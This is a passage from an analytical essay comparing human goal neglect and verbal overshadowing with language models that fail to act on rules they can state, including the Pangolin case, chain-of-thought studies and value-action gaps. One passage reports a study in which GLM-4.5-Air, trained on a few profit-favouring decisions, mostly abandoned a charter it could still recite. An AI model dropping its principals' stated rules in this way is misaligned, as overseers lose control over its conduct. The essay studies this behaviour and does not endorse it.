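The fifth prediction was that verbal rehearsal drops out with practice. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried to produce this effect through training. They let a model reason in writing, then trained it to give the same final answers without the reasoning. The model kept much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks, such as ignoring misleading remarks in a question, but not on school mathematics problems. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber removed the written steps a few at a time during training, and a small model learned to multiply long numbers without writing any working.

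Practice at explaining may also improve quick answers a little. *Thinker* (2025) trained a model to answer a mathematics problem quickly, check the answer, think longer if necessary, and then summarize its reasoning. Its quick answers were right 26.75% of the time, compared with 24.84% for a model trained without the summaries. This difference doesn't show that quick answers had replaced the longer reasoning.

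In the experiment with the invented calculus procedure, Lampinen and colleagues added a short remark to each training example, such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function." A model trained on eight examples did better when the remark came before the answer, but not when it came after. If the remarks had taught the model something lasting about the procedure, they should have helped in either position. It seems more likely that the model needed to write the remark to use it. But eight examples are very little practice, and a remark beginning "This looks like" makes less sense after the answer.

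The prediction therefore holds for some tasks when researchers train for it. In people, rehearsal fades as a by-product of using the rule, whereas Yu and Deng and their colleagues deliberately trained models to do without written reasoning by leaving it out of the training data. None of these experiments showed that a model stops needing written reasoning just by practicing with it more.

### Tasks where thinking in words does harm

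Singh likened GPT-5-mini's lower scores to verbal overshadowing, in which putting a task into words can make people worse at it, but the evidence was weak. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, and checked whether models do worse with chain of thought.

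| Task | Effect of chain of thought on models | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | Accuracy fell in seven of eight models | Yes, with one exception |
| Recognize a face | Accuracy fell in all six models, though not significantly in one | Yes |
| Learn labels that have exceptions to a simple rule | All three models took more than twice as long | Yes |
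| Spot a logical contradiction | Large gains in two models, losses in others | Mixed |
| Judge how much water to put in a glass so that it spills at the same tilt as another | No significant change in five models | No |
| Choose the best of four apartments | Mostly gains | Mostly no |

In the grammar task, each model saw 15 strings produced by a hidden set of rules and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview, so the 36.3-point drop they report for it is measured against GPT-4o. The human result is uncertain too, because only some studies find that people do worse at this task when they try to work out the rules in words.

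The task with exceptions gives the clearest parallel. Models had to learn which of two labels went with each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. Answering directly, GPT-4o got all ten right by the second or third pass through the list. With chain of thought, it still got only about eight right after 15 passes, the score it would get by following the simple rule. People who have to explain the labels also tend to look for a simple rule and get stuck on the exceptions. When Liu and colleagues told the models to go by the licence plates, chain of thought no longer reduced their accuracy.

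Liu and colleagues point to differences between people and models to explain the three tasks without a clear match. The people in the contradiction experiment had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it. People judge the water glasses better when they imagine the movement, and models probably have nothing equivalent. The people choosing an apartment saw 48 statements for four seconds each, while the models had 320 statements available throughout. These explanations are plausible, and Liu and colleagues had reasons to expect such differences, but they also changed the tasks to suit models and acknowledge that those changes could explain the lack of a clear match.

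Three clear matches out of six is a good result, because chain of thought usually helps or makes little difference, and tasks where it does serious harm are hard to find. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the survey, and none showed a larger average drop in performance than theirs. Research on people is evidently a good guide to where chain of thought will do harm.

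It is much weaker evidence that models compile skills. The models had not practised the hidden grammars but were given examples in the prompt. In the matching tasks, the trouble may come from language itself, which captures the details of a face poorly and expresses simple rules more easily than lists of exceptions. People and models could share that limitation even if they acquire skills in completely different ways.

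Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Two later papers extend their finding without repeating the six tasks. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that implicit bias is learned from statistical patterns, as the hidden grammars are. If reasoning interferes with such patterns, it should weaken the bias. In some cases it did, so the interference was beneficial.

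*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple operations on letters and words, such as recognizing palindromes. Given one example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without written reasoning and did worse with it. Gemma4-31B did equally well with or without written reasoning on most of these tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, was almost perfect at finding the longest word in a list. Whether written reasoning hurts performance therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

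## People and models that ignore a rule they can state

Most of the people discussed so far lacked practice, but people also ignore rules that take no practice to follow. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) retells a case from neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who asked a patient with damage to the front of the brain to press a button whenever a light came on. The patient could repeat the instruction but didn't press the button.

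In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) studied this kind of failure, called goal neglect, which came up earlier as an exception to the first prediction. They found it was extremely common after frontal lobe damage and also occurred in some healthy adults. It tends to appear when a task is new, mistakes bring little feedback and there are several requirements to track at once.

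### Reading from the wrong side

In the letter-monitoring task, pairs of letters or digits flash up on the left and right of a screen. A message such as "WATCH RIGHT" tells the participant which side to read aloud. Near the end of each series, a plus sign means that the participant should read the right side from then on, and a minus sign means the left. *Inattention and task switching performance* describes a version in which each pair stays on the screen for a fifth of a second and the sign comes after the tenth of 13 pairs, so the participant has only three pairs left to obey it.

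Patients with frontal damage did about as well as healthy people until the sign appeared. After that they often kept reading from the same side, without hesitating or trying to correct themselves. They could explain what the sign meant both before and after the task. According to Biondo, people who recall the rule at the end are often surprised and embarrassed that they ignored it, and drawing their attention to the rule is enough to make them follow it.

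Neglect is closely related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each. They counted a rule as neglected if a participant got fewer than 25% of its trials right, which happened with 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases, the participant could still state the rule correctly afterwards.

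Scores on these tasks correlated at 0.57 with a standard test of fluid intelligence, compared with only 0.38 for repeating lists of digits, a common test of short-term memory. When the researchers left out every rule that a participant couldn't state at the end, the correlation stayed at 0.57. Forgetting the rules therefore doesn't explain why some people follow them so much less reliably than others.

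### Extra rules that never apply

More rules make neglect more likely, even when the extra rules are irrelevant. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Duncan and others. Participants saw pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. They had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the two shapes matched in colour or form, but not both, and otherwise do nothing. A common mistake was to press the key when the shapes matched in both.

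One group also learned a rule to add together any digits that appeared without shapes. Before the main part of the experiment, the researchers told this group that such digits would not appear, and none did. Both groups then did the same task, but the group with the extra rule was much more likely to neglect one of the other rules.

Duncan and his co-workers concluded that people build a mental model of a task from its instructions, with limited capacity. Bhandari and Duncan tested whether only the total number of rules matters. Each of their tasks mixed two sub-tasks, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In the simple form of the vehicle task, a participant saw a motorbike with two letters under it and had to touch the lower-case letter, unless there was a dot below it, in which case they had to touch the dot instead. The dot appeared on a quarter of the trials.

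The complex form showed four pictures and added two rules for choosing among them. Participants had to choose the motorbike over the car, in the left half of the screen if a minus sign appeared in the middle and in the right half if a plus sign appeared. These extra rules did not change what participants had to do about the dot, and participants followed them about 98% of the time.

In two experiments with a total of 80 people, participants responded correctly to the rare signal 92.4% of the time when the extra rules belonged to the other sub-task, and 82.8% when they belonged to the same one. Neither the total number of rules nor time pressure caused the difference, since the total was the same in both cases and participants could take up to 20 seconds over each response.

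In Bhandari and Duncan's second experiment, half the participants heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other, while the rest heard the rules for both mixed together, step by step. The two groups made much the same mistakes, although Bhandari and Duncan had expected the order to matter. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the natural structure of the task evidently mattered more than how the experimenter presented it.

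The extra rules can also hurt performance when people need only one at a time. In the brain-imaging study *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, a cue told participants which rule to apply at each moment. They missed more targets when the rule came from a set of four than from a set of two.

### Practising the wrong rule

Bhandari and Duncan also examined how neglect develops in both of their experiments, using the 78 cases in which someone got the rare signal right no more than half the time. In the first few trials, these participants gave the right response about 40% of the time and their most common wrong response about as often. Over roughly ten trials, that wrong response almost completely replaced the right one, and the participants became faster.

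Bhandari and Duncan selected these cases for poor performance, so the errors at the end are expected. The mixture of right and wrong responses at the start is more informative. If the participants had lost the rule while listening to the instructions, they should have ignored it from the first trial. Instead, they seem to have had trouble finding the right rule when they needed it, and then settled on whatever they happened to be doing.

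Bhandari and Duncan suggest that this settling may be the process Anderson described, in which people compile instructions into procedures. Anderson's theory allows this, because learners compile the steps they carry out, whether or not those steps follow the instructions. More practice would then make neglect worse. Biondo found something similar. When people had practised for a long time and the event that called for a different response was rare, they made more mistakes, and made more of them late in the task.

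But some neglect starts after the first few trials. Biondo's results suggest that early mistakes mostly come from a badly built model of the task, while later ones fit better with a failure to keep watching for the signal.

### Three-year-olds sorting cards

Young children offer a particularly clear example of ignoring a rule they can state. In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, an experimenter asks a child to sort cards showing pictures such as red rabbits and blue boats, first by shape and then by colour. Many 3-year-olds keep sorting by shape after the rule changes, even though they can say where the red cards and the blue cards now go. Placing a card is no harder under the new rule, so these children don't lack the skill to sort the cards.

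In *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort*, Doebel and Zelazo (2015) combined 426 experimental conditions from 69 reports. They estimated that 41% of children switch sorting rules successfully at age 3 and 88% at age 5.

Philip Zelazo and his colleagues explain the failure by the complexity of the rules. A 3-year-old can use a pair of rules such as "if it's red, it goes here; if it's blue, it goes there". To switch games, the child has to use a higher-order rule to choose between two such pairs: if we are playing the colour game, use the colour rules, and if we are playing the shape game, use the shape rules. On this account, the child knows both pairs but can't yet use the higher-order rule.

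Yuko Munakata's explanation is that knowledge comes in degrees. A child who has just sorted several cards by shape has a strong tendency to do so again. A weak memory of the new rule can still be enough to answer "Where do the red ones go in the colour game?", because nothing in that question suggests a different answer. When the child holds a red rabbit, however, its shape prompts the old response, and the memory of the new rule is too weak to override it.

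The two accounts make different predictions about the questions. In 2001 Munakata and Benjamin Yerys asked children where a card with both features, such as a red rabbit, should go under the new rule. These questions contained the same conflict as the sorting task, and the children no longer did better at answering than at sorting. The apparent gap between knowing and doing had come largely from asking questions that were easier than the sorting task.

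Munakata and Nicholas Cepeda later found that children who switched also answered simple questions about the rules faster than children who didn't, even when both groups answered correctly. A stronger memory of the new rule in the children who switched would predict this difference. Zelazo's account can explain why children fail to switch, but it doesn't obviously predict a difference in speed on such simple questions. The finding is a correlation, though, and whatever makes some children better at switching could also make them answer faster.

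Both accounts can explain why 3-year-olds do better when the experimenter separates the two features, for example by showing a colour next to a shape instead of a coloured shape. Separation weakens the pull of the old response and may also make the two sets of rules easier to keep apart. Bhandari and Duncan cite this result to support their own view, which is closer to Zelazo's because it emphasizes how rules relate to each other.

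### A closer match for Pangolin

Goal neglect matches the chatbot experiments better than the tennis novice does. GPT-3 needed only a reminder in the prompt to reply in German, like a participant who follows the rule once someone points it out. Gemma 2's failure in the button game looks similar, because the model usually worked out which button to press and then pressed another.

The match has an important weakness, because people in these experiments had heard the rules a few minutes earlier and repeated them until they made no mistakes. The nearest equivalent for a model is a rule in the prompt, which models usually follow. GPT-3 was more like a person who read about Pangolin months ago and now has to notice that the description is relevant. That person's difficulty is as much in retrieving the description as in controlling their behavior.

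Munakata drew a similar distinction. She and Bruce Morton built a small neural network that kept the new rule in ongoing activity and the old habit in the strength of its connections. The connections are like a language model's weights, and the ongoing activity is a little like its context. Their simulation is therefore closer to a model whose prompt conflicts with its training than to Pangolin, whose description and competing habits are both in the weights.

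Graded strength is nevertheless a useful idea for Pangolin. Suppose that the stored description favours German with strength r, and that the habit of answering an English question in English opposes it with strength h. A simple formula for the chance that German wins is

p(German) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>h − r</sup>)

When someone asks which language Pangolin uses, no habit competes with the answer, so h is zero. With invented values, and h = 7 for an ordinary question to Pangolin, the formula gives:

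| Strength of the description (r) | Names German when asked | Replies in German |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 11.9% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

Recall looks almost perfect in every row, but the chance of acting on the description varies tenfold. The formula also shows how changing the prompt could have a large effect. If r is 5 and different wording lowers h from 7 to 3, the share of German replies rises from 12% to 88%. Berglund and colleagues saw a similarly large change: GPT-3 answered mostly in German with one prompt and never with another. They didn't measure either strength, so the formula shows only that graded strength could produce their results.

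Zelazo's account is less helpful here. Choosing German for Pangolin and English for ordinary replies requires a two-level rule, but current models can follow such a rule when it is in the prompt, so it can't be too complex for them to use.

### Recall, habit and the number of rules

If goal neglect is the right comparison, models with a stronger memory of a rule should follow it more often. The recall scores in the table are nearly perfect, so they can't test this. An experimenter would need a finer measure of memory, such as the probability that the model gives to the word "German", just as the speed of a child's answer is a finer measure than whether it is correct. The experimenter would also need to compare copies of one model that differ only in how much text about Pangolin they were trained on. Otherwise, the models that remember the rule better and follow it more often might simply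 be better at everything.

The existing evidence is indirect. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, both people and models who stated the hidden rules better also played better, but general ability could explain the correlation. The weak link between GPT-3.5's ability to calculate functions and its ability to define them suggests instead that stating a rule and applying it are less closely related, but this result is just as hard to interpret.

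An experimenter could also copy Munakata and Yerys by including the misleading cue in the question: "A user writes to Pangolin in English about the weather. What language is the reply in?" If a model that normally says "German" now says "English", the gap between what it knows and what it does would be smaller than it seemed.

A second prediction is that a stronger trained habit will make a model break more rules that it can still state. Biondo describes experiments by Kane and Engle on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. When most words matched their ink, so that reading the word usually gave the right answer, neglect was more common in people with less working memory. When most words conflicted with their ink, the task kept reminding people of the rule, and working memory mainly affected how quickly they responded.

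The trading experiment by Baines and colleagues had a similar design, in that GLM-4.5-Air could get most of its training decisions right without using the charter. When a few decisions favoured profit over the charter, the model mostly stopped following the charter but could still state it.

This result matches the prediction, but habit may not be the reason. Only 2% of the decisions went against the charter, which is very little repetition for building a habit. Those decisions were also the only ones that showed which of the two motives the training rewarded. The model may have learned from them that profit was what counted, as a new employee might learn from a few awkward cases that the company doesn't take its code of conduct seriously. An employee who concludes this has decided that the rule doesn't apply, which is different from neglecting it.

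To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary how often they train a model on a response without changing the evidence about the rule. For Pangolin, they could add thousands of ordinary English conversations unrelated to chatbots. If habit is the problem, German replies should become rarer even though nothing in the new text contradicts the description.

The third prediction is that failures grow with the number of rules. In IFScale, a test from 2025, a model has to write a business report that contains up to 500 specified words. When given all 500 words, the best of the 20 models in the original study included about 68%. Models have improved since then, so that figure is probably out of date, but performance fell as instructions were added, as predicted.

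But almost any limited system would show such a decline. Every instruction in IFScale applies at once, and a writer who has to include 500 specified words in one report will leave some out for reasons that have little to do with neglect. The human finding is more surprising, because the extra rule in the 2008 experiment never applied and the participants knew it. To test for the same effect in a model, an experimenter would put a rule in the prompt, add others labeled as irrelevant, and see whether the model follows the first rule less often.

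Bhandari and Duncan's result suggests also varying which part of the task the irrelevant rules concern, while keeping the total number and length of the rules fixed. If a model fails as people do, irrelevant rules should do more harm when they concern the same part of the task as the important rule. A model that simply copes badly with long prompts would not show this difference, so finding it would be much stronger evidence of a resemblance to people than a falling score on a long list.

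Neglect in people also develops over the first ten or so trials. A model's own earlier replies in a conversation may have the same effect. If Pangolin's first reply is in English, it has an English example to follow when it writes the second. To test this, researchers could compare the first reply in a conversation with the tenth, and replace the model's earlier replies with correct ones.

### Stated values and chosen actions

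Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared people and models directly in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave ten models and 47 people a questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of a person, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Participants rated how much each description was like them, then read requests for advice from Reddit and chose among four possible actions, each written by GPT-4o or Qwen-2.5 to express a different value.

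Huang, Qin and colleagues compared how highly people and models rated the ten values with how often each group chose actions that expressed them. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. They describe this as a gap between knowledge and action that both groups share.

The correlations of 0.41 and 0.32 are each across only ten values. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for 0.41 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, and the interval for 0.32 is just as wide. These data can't establish that the link is weak in either group, let alone that it is equally weak in both.

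The similarity also follows almost automatically from the average results, because people and models gave very similar answers to the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.91) and made almost identical choices in the scenarios (0.99). If two groups have nearly the same profile on both tests, the relation between the tests has to be similar too. The wording of the options may partly explain why the average choices were so alike.

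In one of the scenarios, a separated father plans to take his 3-year-old son to his new partner's house, and the mother asks for advice. One option is to use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted in future, and another is to propose a meeting to go over what the parents had agreed. Someone who cares a lot about influence could still choose the meeting because it is better advice, and that wouldn't mean they had failed to act on their values.

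Measurement error can also weaken the correlation. When people saw the same scenario twice with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. Nobody in the experiment acted on the values they chose, although Huang, Qin and colleagues call those values "enacted". Choosing one of four sentences is closer to giving an opinion than to following a rule.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, found poor agreement between stated values and chosen actions in six models. In one example, a model expressed a negative attitude to social power but chose an action that conflicted with that attitude. The gap varied with the value, the country and the topic. This variation doesn't fit well with a single general weakness in turning values into actions, though such a weakness could affect some topics more than others.

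A second experiment by Huang, Qin and colleagues comes closer to separating reciting from acting. They gave four models the same scenarios with two different instructions. One was to pick the option that best expressed a particular value, which tests whether the model recognizes the option that fits the value. The other was to answer as a person who strongly held that value, which tests whether the model follows the value in a role.

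The models picked the intended option 88.7% of the time in the first version and slightly less often in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the biggest drop, at 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The drop was still no more than 10% when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which a model had recognized the right option. So the models mostly acted on a value they could recognize, at least with the instruction in front of them.

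Some of the drop that Huang, Qin and colleagues call "role-play resistance" may be sensible. A person who strongly values achievement doesn't choose the most ambitious option in every family argument, and a model that plays that person realistically would sometimes depart from the most obvious choice too. The researchers didn't give this version to people, so we can't tell from it whether people have the same difficulty.

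### Neglecting a step and failing at it

People who neglect a rule can follow it as soon as they pay attention to it. A model that states the right rule but gives a wrong answer may instead be unable to do what the rule requires. In *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Zhang argued that this is often the problem, because models can explain the principles of arithmetic or logic but can't reliably carry out the computation.

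Singh uses Zhang's term for this, "computational split-brain syndrome", in the study of competing firms. A third model judged principle and execution separately for three questions, to which each of the two models gave 27 answers under each type of prompt. With no special instructions, GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in 10 of its 27 answers and carried out the analysis correctly in 5.

When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to state its principles, then make predictions and then decide, seven answers had the right principle and seven had a correct analysis. Singh concludes that this prompt fully closed the gap, but Singh's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or four answers. The figures are consistent if the gap counts answers with the right principle but an incorrect analysis. In that case, only three of the seven answers with the right principle also had a correct analysis, and the other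 four correct analyses came from answers in which the judge didn't find the right principle.

On the same reading, across all five types of prompt, GPT-5-mini did the analysis correctly in 8 of the 36 answers that identified the right principle (22%) and in 12 of the 99 that did not (12%). Knowing the principle seems to have helped a little, but the numbers are small and the answers come from only three questions. Oddly, more than half of the correct analyses lacked the right principle. The model may have reached the result by another route, or the judge may have applied its two criteria inconsistently.

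Most of these questions require calculation, but another of Singh's is closer to goal neglect. The model is given sales data from two firms and must decide whether customers' travel costs rise in proportion to distance or to distance squared. GPT-5-mini often made the right comparison and then chose the wrong type of cost. It averaged 5.89 out of ten for its reasoning and 3.56 for its conclusions, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored above 8 on both. The last step is a choice between two options, which leaves less room for calculation errors.

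An experimenter could distinguish trouble with execution from goal neglect by giving the model its own correct reasoning and asking only for the next step. If the model still gets the step wrong, it has trouble with execution. If it gets the step right in this test but wrong in a full answer, goal neglect is the better description. Singh's models were not tested this way, so their low scores may show only that the problems were hard.
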